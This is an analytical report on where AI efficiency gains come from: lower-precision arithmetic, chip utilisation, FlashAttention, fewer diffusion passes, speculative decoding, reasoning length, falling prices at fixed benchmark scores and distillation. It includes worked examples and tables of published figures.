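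Rounding a trained model's parameters to fewer bits does more damage the more the model has been trained. Kumar and colleagues found that the added loss grows roughly as a power of the number of training tokens per parameter, and exponentially as the number of bits falls. They argue that a model trained on more text packs more information into each parameter, so rounding destroys more of it. Past a certain point, more training makes the rounded model worse. Models trained at low precision degrade less when developers round them further.

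Compressing a model by lowering its numerical precision is a one-time gain for that model. A developer who has already gone from 16 bits to 4 can do the same with next year's model, but this won't make it cheaper than this year's.

### Utilisation in large training runs

Developers usually calculate utilisation as

U = 6 × N × tokens per second / (number of chips × peak speed)

with an additional term for attention. The measure excludes work that a chip does twice to save memory, since that work does not help the model learn.

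NVIDIA's 2019 report on Megatron-LM gives the speed of the training run, from which one can calculate hardware utilisation. Google's 2022 report on PaLM lists utilisation for that model and three earlier ones, and Meta published figures for Llama 3.1 in 2024.

| Model | Year | Chips | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM, 8.3 billion parameters | 2019 | 512 V100 | 24% |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | V100 | 21% |
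| Gopher | 2021 | 4,096 TPU v3 | 33% |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 2021 | 2,240 A100 | 30% |
| PaLM | 2022 | 6,144 TPU v4 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 8,192 to 16,384 H100 | 38–43% |

Utilisation roughly doubled between 2019 and 2022 and has not clearly risen since. From Megatron-LM to Llama 3.1, the rate of useful arithmetic increased about 440-fold. Using more chips contributed a factor of 32, faster chips 7.9, and better utilisation only 1.7. Raising utilisation from Llama 3.1's 41% to 100% would increase the rate by a further factor of 2.4, but no large run could reach 100% because chips always spend some time exchanging data.

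Published utilisation figures describe a run while it is going well. Dividing all the operations in Llama 3.1 405B's training by all the chip-hours Meta reported gives a utilisation of only about 35%, probably because the chip-hours include interruptions and other work.

Measured utilisation also depends on which peak speed it is compared with. DeepSeek-V3's training, much of it in 8 bits, ran at about 33% of its chips' 16-bit peak, or 17% of their 8-bit peak. Hu's MXFP4 run reached 86% of the 16-bit peak, which is 22% of the chip's 4-bit peak if that peak is four times higher.

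### What FlashAttention changes

Attention used to leave a chip's arithmetic units idle much of the time. For an input of 8,192 tokens, comparing every token with every other produces 67 million scores in each attention head of each layer. The arithmetic units had to wait while older software wrote all of these scores to the chip's main memory and read them back for the next step.

FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, splits the table of scores into tiles small enough for the fast memory next to the arithmetic units. It processes one tile at a time and keeps running totals, so it never needs the whole table. The chip recalculates the scores for the backward pass because this is quicker than fetching them. The result is the same as with standard attention, apart from rounding.

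*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that keeping attention scores out of main memory made some training setups three times faster but sped up others much less. The benefit depends on how much of the training time attention took before the change. Software can save the time spent moving these scores only once.

New chips created new optimisation work. FlashAttention-2 reached up to 73% of peak speed on the A100 but only about 35% on the H100, whose design it did not fully exploit. In 2024, FlashAttention-3 reached up to 75% on the H100. It made attention about twice as fast on that chip, but this only returned utilisation to about the level already reached on the A100.

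### Why utilisation stays flat

The same thing happens to whole training runs. Suppose one training step takes 8 seconds of arithmetic and 2 seconds of waiting for data, so utilisation can be at most 80%. New chips halve the arithmetic time to 4 seconds but do not shorten the wait, so the limit drops to 67%. Engineers then cut the wait to 1 second, which shortens the step from 6 seconds to 5 and raises the limit back to 80%.

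Chips' arithmetic speed has improved faster than their memory bandwidth. The V100 could do about 140 operations in the time it took to read one byte, and the H100 can do about 300. Chips also spend more time waiting in larger clusters because more of them have to exchange results. When Meta went from 8,192 to 16,384 chips for Llama 3.1, utilisation fell from 43% to 41% because each chip had a smaller share of the work.

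Utilisation can therefore stay flat despite a lot of successful engineering. Forecasts based on the number and speed of chips already depend on this work continuing, so adding a separate gain for it would count it twice.

### Gains that need both a chip and software

Gains from lower precision are especially easy to count twice, as both hardware and software progress, because they depend on the chip and the software together. Wang and colleagues simulated 4-bit arithmetic on AMD chips that were not built for it, so they could not measure any speedup. Conversely, 4-bit circuits do not help a developer whose model fails to train in 4 bits.

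Suppose a developer replaces H100s with the same number of GB200 chips, which have about 2.5 times the peak 16-bit throughput. Utilisation at 16 bits stays the same, and training in 4 bits gives a further 1.5x speedup.

| | 16-bit recipe | 4-bit recipe |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1x | No gain |
| GB200 | 2.5x | 3.75x |

A hardware analyst might compare the GB200's 4-bit peak throughput with the H100's 16-bit peak and record a 10x improvement, while the developer's engineers might record 1.5x for their new recipe. Multiplying the two gives 15x, four times the true figure.

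*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses a similar case, in which a new chip and a new recipe together cut the price by 1.3x, and argues that an outsider would count this as hardware progress. This is right for anyone who measures hardware by its peak speed at the precision in use. Software progress then includes only changes in utilisation, which can be negative. Someone who measures all chips by their 16-bit peak can instead credit the 1.5x to lower precision, as long as they don't also count it elsewhere.

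Estimates of effective compute should count the speedup from lower-precision arithmetic only once, as training compute, which is measured in operations regardless of how many bits they use. If 4-bit arithmetic lets a developer do 1.5 times as many operations in the same time, training compute rises 1.5x. The compute-equivalent gain from the 4-bit recipe is then slightly below 1x, because each operation lowers the loss a little less than it would at 16 bits.

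## Iteration count: how many passes a model needs to produce an output

Running a model fewer times per output saves computation, whereas lower precision and better utilisation let a chip do each operation faster. Cutting the number of passes from 1,000 to the minimum of one gives a 1,000x gain, or about ten halvings. Image generators have already achieved nearly all of this gain.

### From a thousand passes towards one

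Most modern image generators are diffusion models. To train one, a developer mixes a real image x with random noise ε:

z = αx + σε

Here α sets the amount of image and σ the amount of noise, with α² + σ² = 1. The network receives z and learns to estimate x. To generate a new image, it starts from pure noise, estimates the clean image, moves a small step towards that estimate and repeats.

Diffusion models remove noise in small steps because many different clean images could have produced the same very noisy one. *Progressive Distillation for Fast Sampling of Diffusion Models* (Salimans and Ho, 2022) explains that the network then predicts a weighted average of these images, which is blurry. As the noise falls, fewer images fit, and the predictions get sharper. The diffusion model that made the approach popular in 2020 took 1,000 steps.

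Faster samplers were the first way to reduce this number. The 2020 model added fresh random noise at each step, but a sampler called DDIM, published the same year, does not. It takes the network's current estimate x̂, works out how much noise that estimate implies, and mixes the two again at a lower noise level:

z_new = α_new × x̂ + σ_new × (z − αx̂)/σ

DDIM adds no fresh randomness during sampling, so the path from noise to image is a smooth curve that the sampler can follow in larger steps. It works on an existing model without retraining, but steps that are too large stray from the curve and degrade the image.

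Progressive distillation trains the network to take larger steps. A student model starts as a copy of the teacher. The teacher takes two DDIM steps from a noisy image, and the student learns to reach the same point in one. Each round therefore halves the number of steps, and the student becomes the teacher for the next round. The student's target is one definite image instead of an average of many, which lets it make sharp predictions even from heavy noise.

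Researchers usually measure image quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). An image-recognition network converts real and generated images into lists of features, and the FID compares the means and correlations of the two sets. Lower is better. Salimans and Ho report these scores on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs:

| Passes | FID with DDIM | FID with progressive distillation |
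|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.16 | – |
| 50 | 4.67 | – |
| 20 | 6.84 | – |
| 10 | 13.36 | – |
| 8 | – | 2.57 |
| 4 | – | 3.00 |
| 2 | – | 4.51 |
| 1 | – | 9.12 |

(The DDIM scores come from an earlier network, so the gap between the columns is not due to distillation alone.)

Salimans and Ho started from 8,192 steps on CIFAR-10 and from 1,024 on three datasets of larger images. Reducing the number of steps to four took no more compute than training the original model. The last two halvings reduced quality the most. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) gives one to four steps as the typical end point of the method.

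### One-pass image models

Later methods made the last halvings work much better. A consistency model learns to turn an image at any noise level directly into a clean one. In 2023 Yang Song and colleagues used this approach to reach an FID of 3.55 on CIFAR-10 in a single pass. MeanFlow, from 2025, learns the average direction of travel between any two noise levels, so it can go from pure noise to a clean image in one pass.

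In *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the repeated steps from generation into training. Their W-Flow model generates a batch of images in one pass. During training, the procedure repeatedly calculates how to move the whole batch slightly closer to the real images, and the network learns to produce the shifted batch directly. By their measurements, W-Flow generates images about 100 times faster than multi-step models with similar scores.

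Xu and Wang (2026), in *An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach*, combined distillation with a second stage of training. They first trained their model, FiST, to imitate a many-step teacher, which gave an FID of 5.23 with three passes. They then trained all three passes together against a second network trained to tell generated images from real ones, and the FID fell to 1.11. The teacher scores 1.42 with 500 passes.

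The next table lists results on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, at 256 by 256 pixels. The 500-pass models take 250 steps and run the network twice per step, once with the requested label and once without.

| Model | Published | Passes | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiT | December 2022 | 500 | 2.27 |
| SiT with REPA | October 2024 | 500 | 1.42 |
| Shortcut | October 2024 | 1 | 10.60 |
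| MeanFlow | May 2025 | 1 | 3.43 |
| Improved MeanFlow | December 2025 | 1 | 1.72 |
| W-Flow | May 2026 | 1 | 1.29 |
| GenFirst | August 2026 | 500 | 0.97 |
| FiST | September 2026 | 1 | 1.47 |
| FiST | September 2026 | 3 | 1.11 |

By the end of 2025, one pass produced a better score than 500 passes had in 2022. The drop from 1,000 passes in 2020 to one in late 2025 is a gain of about 3.5x a year, similar to several estimates of total algorithmic progress in language models. A model needs at least one pass, so reducing the number of passes can't produce any further gains.

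The best scores in this range are a poor guide to how good the images look. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) found that real photographs left out of the training set score 1.68, worse than several of the models, even though people can easily tell the generated images from real ones. They trained a one-pass model directly on the FID and got 0.72. When they measured distance with six feature networks instead of one, their best model was on average 1.89 times as far from the training images as real photographs were. One-pass generation clearly works, but we can't tell from the FID whether it has fully caught up with many passes.

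### Savings from the cost of a pass

Once a model needs only one pass, further efficiency gains have to come from reducing the compute that pass uses. Many of these generators produce a compressed version of the image, which a separate decoder turns into pixels. The decoder runs only once, so its compute hardly mattered when the generator ran 500 times. *One-step Latent-free Image Generation with Pixel Mean Flows* (2026) describes a model, pMF, that produces pixels directly, and gives the figures needed to compare total compute.

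| Model | Generator (billion operations) | Decoder | Total | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT, 500 passes | 59,500 | 310 | 59,810 | 2.27 |
| MeanFlow, one pass | 119 | 310 | 429 | 3.43 |
| pMF, largest version, one pass | 271 | None | 271 | 2.22 |
| pMF, smallest version, one pass | 33 | None | 33 | 3.12 |

Cutting 500 passes to one reduced the total arithmetic by only a factor of 139, because the decoder still needed the same amount. The smallest pMF model, which has no separate decoder, then used 13 times less arithmetic than MeanFlow and scored slightly better. *CrossFlow* (2026) also avoids a separate decoder and reaches an FID of 1.62.

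Better training can also make a smaller network good enough. *Improved Mean Flows* (2025) reports that changing a small one-pass model's training objective and how it receives instructions lowered its FID from 6.17 to 4.09. Han and colleagues' smallest model, with 133 million parameters, has an FID of 1.52, slightly better than that of an earlier one-pass model with 463 million. These gains come from architecture and training, so the limit on the number of passes does not apply to them.

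### Speculative decoding

An ordinary language model needs one pass per token because each new token depends on the ones before it. But a chip serving a single user spends most of each pass reading the model's parameters, so it can process five tokens in hardly more time than one if all five are available at once.

In speculative decoding, a small draft model quickly writes several tokens, and the large model then checks them in one pass. The large model accepts each token with probability min(1, p/q), where p is the probability it gives the token and q is the probability the draft model gave it. A token with a p of 0.3 and a q of 0.5 therefore has a 60% chance of acceptance. At the first rejection, the software discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the tokens to which the draft model gave less probability than the large model did. This makes the text statistically identical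 to what the large model would have written alone.

Suppose the large model accepts each drafted token with probability a, independently of the others, and the draft has g tokens. The first token survives with probability a, the second with a², and so on. Each check also yields one token from the large model itself, either the replacement or, if the whole draft survives, the next token. The expected number of tokens per check is therefore

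1 + a + a² + … + a^g = (1 − a^(g+1)) / (1 − a)

With an acceptance rate of 0.8 and four drafted tokens, this comes to 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 + 0.41, or about 3.36 tokens. If each draft pass takes 5% as long as a pass of the large model, one round takes 1.2 times as long as an ordinary pass, for a speedup of 2.8x. Longer drafts soon stop helping:

| Drafted tokens | Expected tokens per check | Speedup | Tokens the large model processes per token kept |
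|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 1.7x | 1.1 |
| 2 | 2.44 | 2.2x | 1.2 |
| 4 | 3.36 | 2.8x | 1.5 |
| 8 | 4.33 | 3.1x | 2.1 |
| 16 | 4.89 | 2.7x | 3.5 |

The expected number of tokens per pass stays below 1/(1 − a) no matter how long the draft is, and in this example that limit is 5. Raising the acceptance rate a from 0.8 to 0.9 would raise the limit to 10, but the draft model would have to match the large model's predictions more closely while still using little compute.

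The Google researchers who introduced the method in 2022 measured speedups of 2.3x to 3.4x on translation and summarisation with their smallest draft model. Later designs draft from the large model's own internal values, which improves the guesses. One of them, EAGLE-3, achieved speedups of up to 6.5x in 2025.

The last column of the table shows why the speedup shrinks on busy chips. Speculative decoding increases the total arithmetic, which adds little time only if the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle. A chip that serves many users at once reads the parameters once for all of them, so it has little idle capacity. EAGLE-3's developers reported a gain of only 1.38x in total output when the chip handled 64 requests together. In 2024 the developers of vLLM, a program for running language models, measured speedups from speculative decoding of up to 2.8x at low traffic, but slowdowns of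 1.4x to 1.8x at high traffic.

### Multi-token prediction and diffusion language models

In multi-token prediction, the model learns to predict several future tokens, so it needs no separate draft model. Meta researchers reported in 2024 that a model trained to predict four tokens at a time wrote code three times faster. On average, 2.5 of its three extra predictions were correct. DeepSeek-V3 predicts one extra token and accepts it 85–90% of the time. The formula gives 1.85 to 1.9 tokens per pass at that rate, and DeepSeek measured a speedup of 1.8x. Training this way also made Meta's larger models better at programming but its smallest ones worse, so the benefit for learning seems to depend on scale.

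Diffusion language models predict a whole block of tokens at once instead of working from left to right. They start with blank tokens, keep the predictions with the highest confidence and repeat the process until no blanks remain. In 2025 the start-up Inception Labs reported 1,109 tokens a second on an H100 for its Mercury model, and Google reported 1,479 for Gemini Diffusion. Inception Labs claimed speeds up to ten times those of fast conventional models. The figures come from different hardware and models, so they do not isolate the effect of making fewer passes.

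These models produce output faster but don't reduce the arithmetic. An ordinary model writes 32 tokens in 32 passes, processing one token in each. A diffusion model that fills a 32-token block in eight passes makes a quarter as many passes, but it processes all 32 tokens in each one, for a total of 256, or eight times as many as the ordinary model. Even if it needed only one pass, it would do as much arithmetic as the ordinary model. As with speculative decoding, the speed advantage therefore shrinks when a chip is already busy.

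Tokens chosen in the same pass may also fail to fit together. Suppose the next two words should be either "ice cream" or "high school", with equal probability. A model that picks each word separately will write "ice school" or "high cream" half the time. Filling one blank per pass avoids this but gives up the speedup. In 2025 Guhao Feng and colleagues proved that, for a simplified kind of text, a fixed number of passes can produce fluent writing of any length. But if the whole sequence has to be correct, as in a chain of reasoning, the number of passes may have to grow in proportion to the sequence's length.

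Some speedups are large because the baseline was slow. In 2025 NVIDIA researchers made an open diffusion language model up to 27.6 times faster, partly by letting it reuse earlier calculations, as ordinary language models already did. They noted that open diffusion models had often been slower than ordinary ones.

### Reasoning models use more passes

A reasoning model writes a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and each token in that chain takes another pass. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

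In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same gain as reasoning training. They fitted a curve to the scores of OpenAI's non-reasoning models at different amounts of training compute, then used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On a test of difficult science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times its actual training compute. Other tests and models gave gains of 1x to 100x, with a central estimate of around 10x, while reasoning training probably added less than 20% to training compute.

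However, answers took much more compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and turning on extended reasoning increased its output by a further factor of 10 to 20. Epoch AI attributes roughly half of the gain to reasoning training and half to the longer reasoning, assuming that the two models differ only in reasoning training.

A later analysis of the same data suggests that output length matters more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes longer answers even with extended reasoning turned off, so the analysis estimated how it would score if its answers were as long as the older model's.

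| Test | Gain at equal length (percentage points) | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share from length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH level 5) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Harder mathematics (Mock AIME) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

But reinforcement learning also taught the model to use such long chains well, so the last column doesn't mean that the older model could have gained as much just by writing more.

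Whether reasoning saves compute overall depends on how many answers people request. Suppose a model has 100 billion active parameters and took 10^25 FLOP to train, and that reasoning lengthens its answers from 1,000 tokens to 20,000. Each answer then takes 4 × 10^15 FLOP. Suppose also that a model without reasoning would need ten times the training compute to match its accuracy, or another 9 × 10^25 FLOP. If this model were 3.2 times larger, each of its 1,000-token answers would take 6.3 × 10^14 FLOP. The reasoning model would use less compute in total up to 27 billion answers, and more beyond that.

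The gain also varies by task. Reasoning models hardly improved on about a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined, including one that involves identifying where a photograph was taken. They gained most in areas such as mathematics, where software can check the answers.

### Shortening the reasoning

Much of the early reasoning was longer than necessary. In 2025 Bairu Hou and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model under a token limit that they tightened in stages, giving no credit for answers that exceeded it. This halved the length of the model's reasoning on competition mathematics and reduced its performance by only 2%. OpenAI said in August 2025 that GPT-5 outperformed its predecessor o3 with 50–80% fewer output tokens, a 2x to 5x reduction. In November Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.5 matched Claude Sonnet 4.5's best score on a programming benchmark with 76% fewer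 output tokens.

The models in the companies' comparisons differ in more than reasoning length. Opus 4.5 cost two thirds more per output token than Sonnet 4.5 at launch, so using 4.2 times fewer tokens made its output only 2.5 times cheaper.

Developers have also lengthened reasoning to improve accuracy. When DeepSeek updated its R1 model in May 2025, the average length of its reasoning on a mathematics test rose from 12,000 to 23,000 tokens per question, and accuracy rose from 70% to 87.5%. Removing unnecessary steps can bring several gains, but they shrink as the reasoning approaches the minimum length needed to solve the problem, which is unknown for most problems.

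### Reinforcement learning and model scale

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce correct answers that a model sometimes produces. If a model makes 16 attempts at each problem and succeeds 10% of the time, it has an 81% chance of at least one success. At a success rate of 1%, the chance is 15%, and at 0.1%, it is 1.6%. A weak model therefore learns nothing from most hard problems.

Forethought cites this threshold, along with reports that small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones, as signs that the gains depend on scale. DeepSeek's experiments fit this pattern. Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of its 671-billion-parameter model to 71% on a mathematics competition, but a 32-billion-parameter model trained in a similar way reached only 47%. The smaller model reached 73% when it learned from the larger one's outputs instead, so it was evidently large enough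 to reason well, even though reinforcement learning alone had not taught it to.

In October 2025, Devvrit Khatri and colleagues published a larger study, which used more than 400,000 chip-hours. In it, a large mixture-of-experts model outperformed a dense model with 8 billion parameters using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute, and appeared to have a higher performance limit.

This evidence doesn't give a compute-equivalent gain at different scales. The larger models also had more pretraining, and Forethought points out that researchers lack a good measure of how well reasoning skills carry over to unfamiliar problems, though this carryover may be the most important benefit. The gain seems likely to depend somewhat on scale, but no one knows how much. No one can yet calculate a reliable yearly rate of improvement either because, as Epoch AI notes, companies publish too little about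 the compute they use after pretraining.

### How new methods restart the count

Each series of reductions in passes has a limit. Diffusion can't go below one pass, and the savings from speculative decoding and multi-token prediction depend on how well a guess made with little compute can match the full model's output. But a new method can raise the number of passes again, which lets developers start a new series of reductions.

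Before diffusion models took over, the leading image generators were generative adversarial networks, which need only one pass. One of them, StyleGAN-XL, had an FID of 2.30 in 2022 (lower is better). Diffusion models then used hundreds of passes to get better images, and by 2026 researchers had brought the number back to one, with an FID of 1.29. That is 1,000 times fewer passes than the diffusion models of 2020 needed but the same number as StyleGAN-XL, so the progress since StyleGAN-XL is in image quality.

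Reasoning models raised the number of passes for text in the same way. If reasoning makes answers 20 times longer and developers later shorten them by a factor of four, each answer still takes five times as many passes as it did originally. Counting only the 4x saving, and expecting another from each new method, overlooks the larger increase in passes that made the saving possible. A new method may still be worthwhile for the accuracy it adds. Reinforcement learning could also bring repeated gains if it keeps improving what models achieve with the same number of tokens.

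## Falling prices and distillation in deployed models

Shorter reasoning, smaller models, lower precision and better chips all make an answer cheaper to produce. Customers see only the price, which combines these savings with any margin the seller adds.

### What a price series records

Multiplying the cost of an answer by the seller's markup, m, gives its price:

price = m × 2 × N × M × K × P / (S × U)

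A markup of 1 means the seller charges exactly what it costs to run the model. If the markup is below 1, the seller is subsidising its customers.

Suppose an answer costs a company 40 cents to produce and sells for $1. A year later, a model with half as many active parameters answers equally well, chips do 1.3 times as much work per dollar, and a new rival has forced the company to sell at cost. The answer now costs about 15 cents to produce and sells for the same amount. Its price has fallen 6.5-fold, but better algorithms contributed only a factor of 2. Eliminating the margin contributed a factor of 2.5, which will not repeat because the company can't cut its margin again without losing money.

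Researchers usually track the price of a fixed level of performance. METR (2026) calls the underlying quantity "expenditure at fixed score", the minimum spending needed for a model to reach a chosen score. It is finite only for models that can reach that score. A price series therefore begins with the first model that does, which is often large and expensive, so the first drop in the series can be very steep.

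### Prices at fixed benchmark performance

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to isolate the part of the fall that comes from algorithms. They collected archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025, taking the cheapest provider of each model, and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used to complete a benchmark. This gives the price of the whole test, so a model with cheap tokens but very long answers gains no unfair advantage. They then fitted

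ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ × ln(s/(1 − s)) + β₂ × t

where s is the share of questions the model got right and t is time in years. At a fixed score, the price falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) a year.

They repeated the analysis with only open models to remove the effect of competition. Anyone can host an open model, so providers should have little room for a high markup. They then removed the effect of falling hardware prices.

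| Benchmark | All models | Open models | Open models, hardware removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 5.3x (2.4–11.5x) | 4.6x (2.2–9.6x) | 3.2x (1.5–6.8x) |
| Competition mathematics (Mock AIME) | 11.7x (5.3–25.9x) | 4.7x (1.9–11.3x) | 3.3x (1.4–7.9x) |
| Programming (SWE-bench Verified) | 4.7x (0.7–32x) | – | – |

(Yearly price falls, with 90% intervals.)

Gundlach and colleagues summarise the first column as 5–10x a year and the last as about 3x. The programming result is based on 13 data points and is compatible with no fall.

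The hardware step is slightly inconsistent with the source it cites. It multiplies by 0.7, as if the cost of computation fell by 30% a year, but according to that source's title, performance per dollar rises by 30% a year. Dividing by 1.3 instead would leave about 3.5x for algorithms.

The competition step is less certain. Comparing the first two columns suggests that factors other than technology cut prices by 1.15x a year for science and 2.5x for mathematics. But companies charge the same price for a token whatever the question, so a fall in margins should affect both tests about equally. The difference is probably due to noise, or to closed models improving faster at mathematics. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?*, an earlier post, provides some separate evidence of competition. It finds that prices for open models fell more slowly and evenly, and suggests that cheap open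 models may have pushed down the prices of closed ones around May 2024.

The choice of models matters even more. The table leaves out any model that scored worse and cost more than an earlier one. Models from the start of the period had few predecessors to be compared with, while later models had to be good value to stay in. Without this filter, the price of open models at a fixed science score fell by only 1.2x a year, and it rose slightly once hardware progress is removed. For mathematics, the price still fell by 1.9x a year after removing hardware progress. Gundlach and colleagues defend the filter on the grounds that customers who care about cost will choose the best offer, and that developers of the excluded models may have been aiming for speed or other abilities. The 3x figure therefore describes the best offers on the market rather than the typical model.

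The figure also covers much more than new algorithms in the narrow sense. It includes gains from distillation, better data and mixture-of-experts designs, as well as savings in serving, such as speculative decoding and storing parameters in fewer bits. It matches Ho and colleagues' 3x a year for training largely by coincidence, because the two figures measure different things.

Old capabilities became cheaper, but the best available model became 3x to 18x more expensive to run on these benchmarks each year, because developers used larger models and longer reasoning to get higher scores. On the science test, holding the price fixed roughly halves the estimated rate of improvement among the best-value models.

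### Why other price estimates differ

Epoch AI found much faster declines in the price per token. For each of six benchmarks, it fitted a trend to the price of the cheapest model above a given score at each date. The declines ranged from 9x to 900x a year, with a median of 50x. When it used only data from January 2024 onwards, the median rose to 200x.

One price series starts with GPT-4, which cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, Microsoft's Phi-4 exceeded GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond at $0.12 per million tokens. Those two prices imply a fall of about 27x a year, while the fitted trend gives 40x. But some trends are fitted to as few as four models, so one unusually cheap release can change the rate considerably.

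Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower estimates to studying a later period, using a much larger sample and counting the tokens each model uses. Counting tokens probably explains little of the gap for ordinary models. Epoch AI excluded reasoning models, and it found that the cost of complete evaluations had fallen at similar rates to the price per token. The largest discrepancy was between 200x and 400x a year.

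Token prices alone can be misleading for reasoning models, because the number of tokens needed for a task can also change a lot. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million to reach that score. Epoch AI calculates that the cost fell roughly 3x in these eight months, or about 5x a year, even though the price per token had about tripled.

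The slowest estimate comes from *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which measured prices across the whole market instead of following the cheapest models. It combined scores on 64 benchmarks into one capability scale and estimated how posted prices changed at constant capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token fell about 40% (1.7x) a year, with a 95% interval of 1.1x to 2.4x. The central estimate shows no fall in the last seven months.

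| Estimate | What it follows | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, per token | Cheapest model above a score | 2021 to early 2025 | 9–900x, median 50x |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Cheapest way to reach a level of performance | Since 2023 | 13x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of a whole benchmark, best-value models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5–10x |
| Zhu, per token | Posted prices across the market | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7x |
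| Zhu, per task | Posted prices times tokens used | April 2025 to July 2026 | Direction unclear |

The last row has no number because the sign of the result depends on the method and the months covered. In logarithms, the price per completed task rose by 0.31 a year from April 2025 and by 0.79 from September 2025, but fell by 0.48 from March 2026. Every interval includes zero, and Zhu has withdrawn the per-task result of his first version. The main problem is that he had only one measurement of each model's token use, from July or August 2026, and had to apply it to all earlier months. His data also include only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch AI's record-low costs. His data therefore can't contradict the 13x estimate, which also allows the customer to choose the cheapest reasoning setting.

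Zhu also found that the fall came mainly from new models, since prices of models already on sale barely moved. Half of the total decline came in two months, February and September 2025, when new models entered the market. GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini, the small versions of GPT-5, account for most of the September drop, and the small versions of GPT-4.1 account for nearly all of a similar drop in May. OpenAI has not published how it trained these models, but distillation is a common way to produce small models.

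### How distillation works

Distillation transfers abilities from an expensive model, the teacher, to a cheaper one, the student:

1. The developer trains the teacher, or obtains access to one.
2. The teacher processes a large set of texts or problems, and the developer records its outputs.
3. The student trains to reproduce these outputs.
4. The developer serves the student to customers and no longer needs to run the teacher for them.

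The outputs can be finished answers or the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Probabilities carry more information. After "She poured herself a cup of", ordinary training text might contain only the word "tea". A teacher might give "tea" 50%, "coffee" 40% and "water" 3%, which tells the student about several plausible continuations at once. The student then minimises

loss = −Σ p × ln q

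where p is the teacher's probability for a token, q is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With finished answers, the student has to learn from one choice at a time, but the developer needs only the teacher's text, which even a competitor's paid service will supply.

An early example is DistilBERT, released in 2019 as a smaller copy of Google's language model BERT. Epoch AI reports that it kept 97% of BERT's capability with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. Training therefore took about 33 times less compute, but running the model takes only about 1.7 times less if compute is proportional to parameters.

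In 2025, Alibaba compared two ways to continue training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had already learned from a teacher model's finished answers. Reinforcement learning raised its score on a mathematics competition to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU-hours. Further distillation, in which the model wrote its own answers and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each token, raised the score to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU-hours, about a tenth as many. Neither GPU-hour figure includes training the teacher.

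A student model can also match its teacher on particular tests. Microsoft trained the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 on large amounts of synthetic text, with GPT-4o as a teacher. In Epoch AI's data, both models score 53% on GPQA Diamond, and Phi-4, released seven months later, cost about 60 times less per token. The two may not be equally useful, since a small model may do well on science questions but know less about other subjects.

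### One large step or a continuing fall

Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that distillation is the main reason the cost of running models at a fixed quality falls 3x a year. As the largest models improve, the small models distilled from them also improve and reach quality levels that used to require a larger model.

A commenter objected that the invention of distillation gave small models one large advantage, and that this advantage has not grown since. If Google's Gemini 3 Flash trails Gemini 3 Pro by about as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash trailed Gemini 2.5 Pro, then small models have only kept pace with large ones, and distillation has added nothing new between the two generations.

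Byrnes replied with an example in which one developer distils an older version of Claude Opus into a model with 100 billion parameters, and another distils a newer version into one with 40 billion. The two distilled models might have the same scores, because the better teacher makes up for the second model's smaller size. The commenter accepted that better teachers improve models of a fixed size, but counted this largely as an improvement in data.

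A simple example shows how both can be right. Suppose the best teacher has 400 billion active parameters, scores 60 points and gains 10 points a year without getting larger. A student distilled from it loses 5 points each time its size is halved, and a small model trained without a teacher scores 10 points lower than a student of the same size. How large must a model be to score 50?

| Year | Teacher's score | Size with distillation | Size without it | Saving from distillation |
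|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 100 billion | 400 billion | 4x |
| 1 | 70 | 25 billion | 100 billion | 4x |
| 2 | 80 | 6.3 billion | 25 billion | 4x |
| 3 | 90 | 1.6 billion | 6.3 billion | 4x |

The required size falls 4x every year in both columns, while distillation always saves the same 4x. If developers adopted it between years 0 and 1, the required size would fall from 400 billion to 25 billion in that year, a factor of 16, and then by 4x a year as before. In general, if teachers gain g points a year, each halving costs k points and distillation is worth d points, the required size falls by

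2^(g/k) every year, and by a further 2^(d/k) once.

The yearly rate depends on the teachers' progress, g, while the one-time gain depends on the benefit of distillation, d. The commenter is right about the benefit of distillation, and Byrnes is right that students keep getting smaller.

This doesn't settle whether distillation is the main cause of the fall, because the table assumes that small models without a teacher also gain 10 points a year. They would if progress came from better architectures and better human-written text, which developers can use at any size. But if teachers improved only because their training runs grew, and small models trained alone did not improve, the required size without distillation would stay at 400 billion, and the saving would grow from 4x to 16x, 64x and 256x. Distillation would then be responsible for the whole continuing fall, as Byrnes proposes, but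 the fall would still end when the teachers stopped improving.

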